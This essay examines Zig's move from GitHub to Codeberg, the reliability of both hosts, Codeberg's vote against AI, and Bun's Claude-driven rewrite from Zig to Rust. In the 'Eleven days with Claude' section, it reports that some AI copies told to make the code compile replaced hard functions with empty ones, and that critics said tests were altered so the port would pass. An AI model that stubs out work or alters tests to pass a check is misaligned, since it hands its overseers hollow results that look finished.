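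### GitHub's reliability after Zig left

GitHub became less reliable in the months after Zig left. GitHub (2025) counted four incidents in October 2025, the month before the move. GitHub (2026) counted nine in May, and its later reports give six for June, eight for July and five for August. Oleksy (2026), in *GitHub availability report*, counted two in September and eight in the next month's report. These figures include minor faults, and some incidents affected only one feature.

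Actions was among the services that suffered most. The reports by GitHub (2026) for July and GitHub (2026) for August describe these outages.

| Date in 2026 | Length | Effect on Actions | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 9 hours | 8% of runs on GitHub's machines started over five minutes late; 2% never started | Overloaded data service |
| 19–20 July | 5 hours | About 9% of jobs on projects' own machines waited over five minutes | Expired security certificate |
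| 25 July | 28 and 40 minutes | At worst, 60% of runs failed | Maintenance on two server regions at once |
| 6 August | 11 hours | A large share of runs failed to start or finish | Routine update with too little spare capacity |
| 17 August | 8 hours | Errors in Actions and most of GitHub | Traffic peak that overwhelmed one data centre |
| 26 August | 3 hours | Runs failed to start or started late | Overloaded database |

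These outages would have affected Zig even if it had used its own machines. The expired certificate on 19 July cut off such machines in particular, and on 6 and 26 August some of them stayed stuck after the rest of Actions had recovered. The 6 August outage, which GitHub called "unacceptable", also resembled what Kelley had described nine months earlier. A hidden bug gave runners jobs that GitHub had already cancelled, and the runners kept retrying them instead of taking real work.

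A fault on 23 April was worse in one respect because it affected the code itself. GitHub's merge queue, which merges several pull requests in turn, silently undid earlier changes in 658 repositories. The old versions were still in Git, but GitHub could not repair every repository automatically.

In April 2026 GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, apologised for recent failures and attributed the strain mainly to AI agents, which create repositories, open pull requests and trigger tests much faster than people do. GitHub had started work in October 2025 to increase its capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was planning for a thirtyfold increase. A software executive quoted in ITPro's *The GitHub outage explained* expected commits on GitHub to rise by 1,400% from 2025 to 2026, mostly because of AI tools.

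Fedorov dates the sharp acceleration to the second half of December 2025, weeks after Zig left, so it can't explain the failures that made Zig leave. It does suggest that Kelley was right to expect GitHub to get worse, although he predicted that GitHub would neglect its service, and the main problem in 2026 was too much traffic.

### Codeberg's reliability

Codeberg has had problems too. On the day of the announcement, a Ziggit user waited half a minute for Zig's new page to load, probably because so many people were viewing it. Six days later, someone attacked Codeberg by flooding it with traffic. In *Codeberg Is Down* (2025), a discussion of that attack, one person reported that software updates were failing because they needed files from Codeberg. heise's *Codeberg* describes earlier attacks in February 2025, a wave of spam and similar floods that the volunteers behind Codeberg suspected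 were politically motivated, so Kelley could have known about the risk when he chose Codeberg.

The record for 2026 is incomplete. *Codeberg Outage History* (2026), from the status-page monitoring company Pingoru, starts in April and lists five incidents up to early November, two of them long. A power cut on 28 June led to an incident that stayed open for more than three days, and from 31 July to 1 October Codeberg was slower for logged-out visitors. An open incident doesn't mean the site was down throughout. There may also have been other incidents, since on 5 May the status page carried the notice "We're no longer using incidents", according to Pingoru's *Codeberg incident* (2026). Comparing Codeberg's five incidents with GitHub's 38 between May and October would therefore mean very little.

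The critic blue complained in October 2026 that Zig had given up a mature platform for a smaller, less proven one "beset with reliability issues". The slow summer supports this for visitors who only wanted to read the code, but it probably affected contributors less, since most of them log in. Kelley had moved to get his tests back. He said in the interview that the CI server "works again", and his team has since finished version 0.17.0, which would have been very difficult without working tests.

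AI burdens Codeberg as well as GitHub, so Zig did not escape the problem by moving. GitHub has to cope with agents, while Codeberg has to cope with AI companies' crawlers. Codeberg also pays more for hardware because AI companies are buying so much of it. A type of drive that cost it €700 some years ago now costs €3,700 and is often out of stock. GitHub can get more capacity by moving to Microsoft's data centres, but Codeberg relies on donations to pay for it.

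### AI submissions and visibility

Leaving GitHub doesn't seem to have reduced AI submissions, which Kelley had hoped for as a bonus, since he was still complaining in the interview that they were relentless. He didn't give numbers, so they may have fallen from an even higher level. But a few months later the team wrote a longer and stricter AI rule, which it probably wouldn't have needed if the move had solved the problem.

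The move didn't keep AI contributions out because, although the Copilot button is gone, people can paste a chatbot's answer into any website, and Codeberg lets them sign in with their GitHub account. This easy access keeps honest newcomers from giving up, but it also lets in the people Kelley wants to keep out. AI-written pull requests also became much more common across open source in the same months, so Zig might have received more of them wherever it was hosted.

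Critics also worried that fewer people would discover Zig after it left GitHub. Kelley said he didn't understand this concern at all, because a forge is "not really a marketing arm of the project". He thinks people find Zig through talks, videos and local meetups called Zig Day, and that the forge only affects how convenient it is to work on the language.

Ziggit users disagreed about this. One who had a project on Codeberg found its search far behind GitHub's and thought the site would remain niche unless search improved. Another, who maintains a Java library, had got more visitors from very old Reddit posts than from GitHub. Being easy to find on a forge probably matters less for Zig, which people look for by name, than for an unknown library that people may need to stumble on. The controversy also brought Codeberg some attention. One commenter on the December attack had never heard of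 Codeberg and expected to remember both its name and Zig's.

Contributors have not left Zig either. Version 0.17.0, the first that the team developed entirely on Codeberg, had more than 200 contributors, which is good evidence that existing contributors were willing to move. It is weaker evidence about people who would have discovered Zig on GitHub, since no count includes them.

### Codeberg's vote on AI

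Codeberg belongs to an association whose members vote on its policies once a year. In July 2026 they passed two motions about LLMs. The first commits Codeberg to not using its users' code or data to train AI. The second bans "vibe-coded" projects from the site. The second motion passed by 358 votes to 144, with 14 abstentions, and about half the active members took part.

One of Codeberg's reasons for the ban is the cost of hosting such projects. It says some have a single developer and almost no users, yet run heavy tests, publish frequent large releases and use as much of its resources as some of the biggest community projects. It does not want to spend donations on what it calls "ghost projects". The members also took a position on AI itself in the first motion, which states that these technologies are incompatible with creating and maintaining free software responsibly.

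The programmer Armin Ronacher, who wants GitHub to have real competition, objected the next day. Ronacher (2026), in *Codeberg Divides*, accepts that the association was entitled to make this decision, but argues that a majority can still vote that some of the people who depend on a service no longer belong there. Ronacher most needs a host to be predictable, dependable and reasonably neutral about the legal open-source software on it, and thinks that a democratic host without a clear constitution could be worse in this respect than a company.

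Ronacher also thinks that nobody can apply the rule fairly. The new terms exclude projects that "mostly" consist of AI-written code, but Ronacher could not say how much of many of their own recent projects AI had written, so moderators will have to guess. Ronacher would have preferred either a complete ban or rules against nuisances such as automated spam and excessive use of the servers. Kelley similarly defends Zig's ban as easier to enforce than one with exceptions, although Ronacher thinks that open source should welcome LLMs that people use well.

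Codeberg could have addressed its practical complaint with rules about resource use, regardless of who wrote the code. A useless project written by hand can also burden the servers, and a small AI-written program costs almost nothing to host. Hosting costs explain why Codeberg wanted a rule, but its choice of a rule about AI-written code mostly reflects its members' view of AI.

Zig's own rule is much stricter, so the vote doesn't threaten the project, but Zig users who have an AI write most of a program now have to host it somewhere other than Codeberg. The vote also counts against Kelley's reason for choosing a nonprofit. He expected Codeberg to keep doing what it was doing, and within eight months it had changed which projects it would accept. That change suited him, and Zig's team can join the association and vote on future changes, which it could never do at GitHub. If most members disagreed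 with the team, it would be outvoted. Zig could then move its code again as easily as before, though its issues would be spread over three websites.

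## Bun and Ghostty, two Zig projects that use AI heavily

Bun and Ghostty were both written in Zig, and their developers rely heavily on AI. In May 2026, Bun's team moved it to another language. In June, Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, promised the Zig Software Foundation another $400,000.

### Bun's faster compiler

The team behind Bun, which runs JavaScript programs, kept its own fork of the Zig compiler and announced in April 2026 that the fork compiled Bun four times faster. The speedup came from two changes. The first used several processor cores for semantic analysis, in which the compiler works out what each name and type means and checks for errors. The second split up the work for LLVM, which turns the checked program into machine code, so that LLVM could process several pieces at once.

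Other Zig users might have liked a faster compiler too. But in a statement quoted by Willison, Bun's team said it didn't plan to submit the change to Zig because Zig has "a strict ban on LLM-authored contributions". That made the patch look like a clear example of an improvement Zig was missing because of the ban.

A Zig core contributor disagreed in the Ziggit thread *Bun’s Zig fork got 4x faster compilation times*. The contributor wrote that AI was irrelevant because the team would not have wanted the patch anyway.

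Zig's team has long planned to make semantic analysis parallel, but it thinks the language has to change first. In older versions, whether a program compiled could depend on the order in which the compiler examined its types and declarations. This problem stayed hidden because a single thread always used the same order. With several threads, the order depends on their timing, so an unchanged program can compile once and then fail with a meaningless error. Zig 0.16.0 changed the rules for types to remove this dependence, but Bun's fork didn't include those changes. The contributor mentioned builds that fail 30% of the time, apparently as an illustration, and gave no failure rate for Bun's builds.

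The contributor did not object in principle to dividing up LLVM's work for debug builds, the quick builds programmers make while working. But LLVM is slow however the work is divided, and the 20 seconds Bun's team reported is still a long wait after every edit. Zig's team has focused on its own code generator and incremental compilation, which redoes only what an edit affects. The contributor timed both on Zig's own compiler, using version 0.16.0.

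| Build of the Zig compiler | Time |
|---|---|
| From scratch, with LLVM | 2 minutes |
| From scratch, with Zig's own code generator | 31 seconds |
| After a small edit, with incremental compilation | 0.2 to 0.4 seconds |

Zig's own code generator was therefore about as big an improvement as Bun's patch, and incremental compilation was a far bigger one. But the test used a program other than Bun, and Zig still needs LLVM for release builds. The new code generator was also not yet stable on the ARM processors in recent Macs, so to use it, their owners had to build for Intel processors and run the result through Apple's translation software.

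Buz, an experimental fork of Bun that remains in Zig, now supports incremental builds of less than a second. It uses Zig's development version, and its developer rewrote the build setup, so Bun's team would have needed to do some work to get the same result in April.

Zig therefore lost little by not getting this patch, but it may have lost some help with the design. Without the ban, Bun's engineers could have sent the patch, heard what was wrong with it and offered to work on the part that had to come first. Even with the ban, they could have discussed the problem in their own words and written the code by hand, but they had little reason to, since they do most of their work with AI and could keep a fork.

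### Why Bun moved to Rust

Within days Jarred Sumner, Bun's creator, was trying out an unreleased Anthropic model by having it rewrite Bun in Rust. According to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*, on 5 May he called the speculation about a move exaggerated and suggested that Bun might never use the new code. He merged it on 14 May.

Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives memory bugs as the reason. JavaScript's garbage collector releases memory automatically and Zig doesn't, so Bun has to manage both kinds at once. For example, Bun's code might look up a network stream in a table and then run the user's JavaScript. If that JavaScript adds to the table, the table may move in memory while Bun still has the old address. Using that address can crash the program or corrupt its data. Other bugs released the same memory twice or never released it.

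In Zig, programmers must write the cleanup wherever it is needed. Rust does most of it automatically, and its compiler rejects many programs that would use memory after releasing it. Sumner had considered staying with Zig and adopting a strict style guide, with special types to record which part of the program owned each piece of memory. He disliked this because the code would be clumsier than Rust code and the compiler would guarantee less. He didn't blame Zig for the bugs, and wrote that other Zig projects don't have them because few programs mix the two kinds of memory.

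He doesn't mention Zig's AI ban in his explanation of why he chose Rust. But when he merged the port, OpenNET's *Утверждён перевод JavaScript-платформы Bun на язык Rust* reported that the reasons given earlier included disagreements with Zig's developers about AI-written code and Zig's repeated changes that break existing programs. OpenNET didn't say who had given those reasons.

The ban could have made leaving Zig more attractive. Bun's team had to maintain its own compiler, to which it had added a tool for detecting memory errors, and it could not contribute AI-written code to Zig. The port began only days after the team's statement about upstreaming. But lifting the ban would not have fixed Bun's memory bugs. Automatic cleanup goes against Zig's design, which avoids running code that the programmer cannot see in the source. The memory bugs were reason enough for the move, and the ban was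 at most a secondary reason.

### Eleven days with Claude

A year earlier, the bugs might not have been enough reason to rewrite Bun. It had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, in 1,448 files, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it by hand. He says he would never have stopped other work for that long.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write up the results as a guide. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy translated a file, two others saw only the resulting change and looked for reasons it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections.

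At first, the copies interfered with each other's work in Git, and when Sumner told them to get the code to compile, some replaced difficult functions with empty ones. He mostly dealt with such problems by changing the instructions rather than the code. The first full translation had about 16,000 compiler errors. Once it compiled, the copies worked through Bun's tests, which are written in TypeScript and so could check the Rust version as easily as the Zig one. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six combinations of processor and operating system.

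The work used about $165,000 worth of Claude at Anthropic's customer prices, which is more than half of what ZSF paid all its contractors in 2024. Sumner works for Anthropic, so he didn't have to pay those prices, and the company benefits from stories about its model succeeding.

In Gergely's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Hashimoto calls the price "an incredible deal", though he hadn't checked the figure. He thinks this model works best on hard, focused tasks where success is easy to measure. Gergely adds that such a port needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, a thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend a lot without knowing whether the port will work. First-time contributors to Zig rarely have all of these.

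### How the port has fared

By July, Sumner knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version but broke in the Rust one, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, programmers use assertions to check that something is true while a program runs. Zig always runs the code inside an assertion, but Claude chose a kind of Rust assertion that release builds leave out, along with any code inside it. One of these assertions also added a file to a list that Bun needed, so release builds never added the file, and some web pages stopped updating when their code changed. Another bug occurred because Claude had left a placeholder instead of a table's real size, and large projects filled the table.

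Sumner compared these with 128 bugs that the port had fixed from the last Zig version. About 4% of the Rust code was still in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't give its usual guarantees. Some of these blocks will remain because Bun relies on large libraries written in C and C++.

Anthropic was the first big user of the Rust version. Claude Code has run on it since 17 June, and Sumner reported that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in an installed copy, which supports Sumner's account. Prisma, which makes database tools, also put the Rust version into production on its hosting service before there was a stable release.

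That release took longer than the port. On 27 July, Lockwood (2026) pointed out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* that Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release. Lockwood also doubted that $165,000 was the full cost, because Anthropic's employees and Claude were still working on the code. If that work cost $10,000 a day, the total would be nearing $800,000, but the daily figure is a guess.

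Lockwood's count of pull requests is more reliable. On 9 July Bun had 1,277 open pull requests from its own AI bot, and 18 days later it had 2,475. The later figure is about twelve times the backlog Kelley described at Zig. Some of these changes may be trivial, but even Bun, which welcomes AI and belongs to an AI company, was producing changes faster than it could merge them.

Bun 1.4, the first stable version in Rust, came out on 20 August. *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026) announces fixes for more than 2,900 issues, but the count starts from version 1.3.0 and includes later releases in Zig. It also reports large memory savings. A test server built with the Express framework peaked at 92 megabytes under load, down from 169. Much of the savings came from changes to the memory allocator and the garbage collector, which Bun's team could have made without moving to Rust.

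In early September, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) fixed 202 issues but introduced a bug that stopped programs using the Elysia framework from loading after Bun had packaged them. *Bun v1.4.2* (dylan, 2026) fixed that bug the next day, along with another regression and two rare crashes. Like any program of its size, Bun still has bugs, but the port works and people use it every day.

### Kelley's reply

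A day after Sumner's post, Kelley (2026) replied in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* that he was relieved Bun had left Zig. His team reads the code of projects that use Zig, and it had become "increasingly horrified" by Bun's. In his view, Bun's team added features too fast, piled one workaround on another, misused assertions and ignored his team's advice. Because Bun was the best-known Zig program, people blamed its memory bugs on the language.

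The sale to Anthropic, whose Claude Code runs on Bun, also caused problems for Zig. Kelley wrote that this link alone caused a surge of AI-written contributions and brought AI enthusiasts into Zig's communities. He gave no figures, but if he is right, some of the AI contributions he complained about in the JetBrains interview were due to Bun's link with Anthropic rather than to AI in general, and they should have eased after Bun left.

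Kelley, who has called AI contributions worthless, also conceded that he "didn't think the technology was there" for such a port, and that Sumner had done it. He still called the result a million lines of "unreviewed slop".

Kelley's main technical argument is that Sumner offered a false choice between a style guide and a language that prevents bugs. Kelley wrote that most bugs disappear when people spend time finding them, and he named TigerBeetle as a Zig project that does this. Sumner had written that other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs, but he attributes this to Bun's unusual mix of two kinds of memory. TigerBeetle doesn't have that mix, so its record doesn't show that more care would have been enough for Bun.

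Kelley also asked how the tests could be good enough to approve the port if they had missed so many bugs in the Zig version. Part of the answer is that a port only has to behave as the old program did, and tests can show that it does even if both versions share the same undiscovered bugs. But tests can also miss new bugs, as the 19 regressions show. "Unreviewed" is accurate only if AI reviewers don't count. The news report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) says that no person had read the whole port line by line, but that Bun's team had checked it with AI reviewers, tests and some reading by hand. Techzine mentions critics who said that the team had altered some tests so that the port would pass. Sumner wrote that the team had skipped or deleted none, but that doesn't rule out altering them.

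Kelley's argument is stronger on the benefits Sumner credited to Rust. Some of the extra speed came from link-time optimisation, in which the compiler improves the program as a whole when it joins the parts together. Zig has this feature too. Some of the reduction in file size came from trimming a text-handling library and changing build settings. Kelley thinks Bun's team should have done this work years ago in Zig.

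OpenNET's *Представлены Buz и Cruller, форки JavaScript-платформы Bun, продолжающие развитие на языке Zig* describes Cruller, another fork of Bun that stays in Zig. Cruller is 18% smaller than the last Zig version of Bun, close to the 20% reduction that Sumner's team reported for Rust. But Cruller leaves out Bun's package manager, database clients and test system, so it should be smaller anyway.

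### The dispute about fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it fail. Sumner had listed it among the precautions his team took before the port, and wrote that they fuzzed Bun around the clock with Fuzzilli, a tool for testing JavaScript engines. Kelley replied that on calls with his team, Bun's developers had said they weren't fuzzing anything, and he called Sumner's claim "an outright fabrication".

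Sumner answered with links to Bun's public code, which show that his team added support for Fuzzilli in late November 2025. That refutes the charge of fabrication, but Kelley may still have remembered the calls correctly. The two teams stopped meeting after the sale to Anthropic in December, and Bun's developers may have said what he recalls before adding that support. The links also don't show when the fuzzing became continuous. The first bugs that people have traced to it date from about April 2026.

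Kelley later withdrew the word "fabrication" and wrote instead that Sumner had implied his team was diligently fuzzing. He also rewrote his conclusion after readers took the post for a personal attack. The new version attributes the break to the two projects' different values rather than to either language. Some developers who like Zig had sided with Sumner. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), for example, calls Bun's decision understandable and well executed and Kelley's response disappointing.

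### What Zig lost

Bun's company had given ZSF $60,000 a year, about 9% of ZSF's 2024 income. Kelley wrote that the payments "silently stopped" after the sale to Anthropic and that ZSF had prepared for this. At the contractors' rate, $60,000 would pay for 1,000 hours of work on Zig.

This should not all be counted as a cost of the AI ban. The donation stopped before Bun's team publicly complained about the ban, and it was partly an investment, since Sumner was building a product on Zig when he gave the money. A new owner might have ended it whatever Zig's AI policy was. Kelley had expected to lose it whenever somebody bought Bun.

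Zig also lost its best-known user, Bun, though some people are still developing forks of it in Zig. Buz started from the last version before the port, and Cruller from the last release written in Zig. The developer of Buz opposes AI but is using it to clean up about 600,000 lines that he considers AI slop, because he thinks nobody could do it by hand. He refuses pull requests from people until he has finished, and hopes to maintain Buz without AI afterwards.

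### Ghostty and Hashimoto's pledges

Ghostty shows that a project can use AI heavily without breaking with Zig. On 21 June 2026, about five weeks after Bun's port, Hashimoto pledged $400,000 to ZSF over two years, which together with his 2024 pledge makes $700,000. The new pledge comes to $200,000 a year, up from $150,000, and the increase alone replaces most of what Bun used to give.

Hashimoto praised contributor poker and the AI ban by name, and wrote that the philosophy behind them attracts and develops some of the most talented people in open source. He also wrote that his opinions don't fully match ZSF's. He is frustrated by AI's harm to open source but has published accounts of using AI to build real features.

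He reconciles the two by treating the ban as Zig's own business. He wrote that open source is great partly because projects can be "weird and different" and can set boundaries that don't make sense to everyone. He can respect the ban at Zig without thinking that one would suit Ghostty. He applied the same reasoning to Bun, saying he had no problem with what its team did and that people had been too quick to make villains of each other.

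Hashimoto's position is coherent, and it shows that a programmer who depends on AI can also depend on Zig and that the ban hasn't driven away ZSF's largest donor. It isn't evidence that the ban works, because he judges the ban from the outside and likes Zig for other reasons, chiefly its quality and that it let him build Ghostty as he wanted.

Hashimoto's support may also reassure other users. In a Ziggit thread on his pledge, someone replying on behalf of ZSF wrote that company executives see Zig as riskier than most languages, and that a public donation reassures them that the money won't run out tomorrow. The same person preferred modest, repeated donations to one huge sum, because ZSF then never has to do something it dislikes to keep the money coming, and Hashimoto can stop donating if he objects to what ZSF does.

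### Whether Zig is a poor choice for its users

In October 2026 the critic blue argued on ByteCode.News that Zig's management seems "determined to make it a bad choice" for people who want to use it. The essay lists four grievances: the language keeps changing, the AI policy shuts out legitimate ways of working, Kelley was hostile to Bun, and Zig left GitHub for a less reliable host.

Most people who use a programming language never send it a patch, so Zig's ban hardly affects them. The complaint about AI confuses these users with contributors.

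| What a Zig user wants to do | Does Zig allow it? |
|---|---|
| Write a program in Zig with an LLM | Yes |
| Change a private copy of the compiler with an LLM | Yes |
| Send that change to Zig | No |
| Report a compiler bug that an LLM found | No |
| Post an LLM-edited question in Zig's official chat | No |

The ban is a burden on a company like Bun's, which uses AI to change the compiler itself. It has to keep those changes in a fork and update them for every new version of Zig, or pay someone to rewrite them by hand. Few Zig users are in that position. Hashimoto isn't, because he contributed to Zig for years and can write a patch himself if Ghostty needs one.

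Bug reports may be a more common difficulty. Suppose Claude writes a program for someone and the Zig compiler crashes on it. It's unclear under the rule whether Claude "found" that bug. A careful user could reproduce the crash and describe it without an LLM, but some won't bother, and the bug will stay in the compiler. Nobody has counted how often this happens.

The charge of instability, which has nothing to do with AI, is much stronger. Version 0.15.1 changed how Zig programs read and write data, 0.16 continued that change, and 0.17 brought others. With each version, users have to rewrite code and wait for the libraries they rely on to catch up, or stay on an old compiler. One commenter in the Ziggit thread on Hashimoto's pledge wrote that commercial Zig projects are stuck on version 0.14 or even 0.13 because updating isn't worth the money. Ghostty and TigerBeetle show that a determined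 team can cope with these changes, but a company choosing a language has good reason to count the instability against Zig.

AI can reduce that burden, and the ban doesn't stop users from using it. Cruller's developer used AI to help move the code from Zig 0.15 to 0.16 and to write tests, but people made the design decisions and reviewed the code.

Kelley has partly conceded the complaint about hostility. In his revised post he apologised to Zig users who might now fear the same treatment if they left. He called Bun the one exception among ZSF's relationships with people who use Zig openly, and said plenty of others had moved to another language without any fuss.

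More of them may do so if ports like Bun's become routine. Sumner wrote that until very recently, choosing a language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his. A company with thorough tests and enough money can now reverse that decision. That makes it less risky to start a project in Zig, and easier to leave if the next breaking change is too disruptive.
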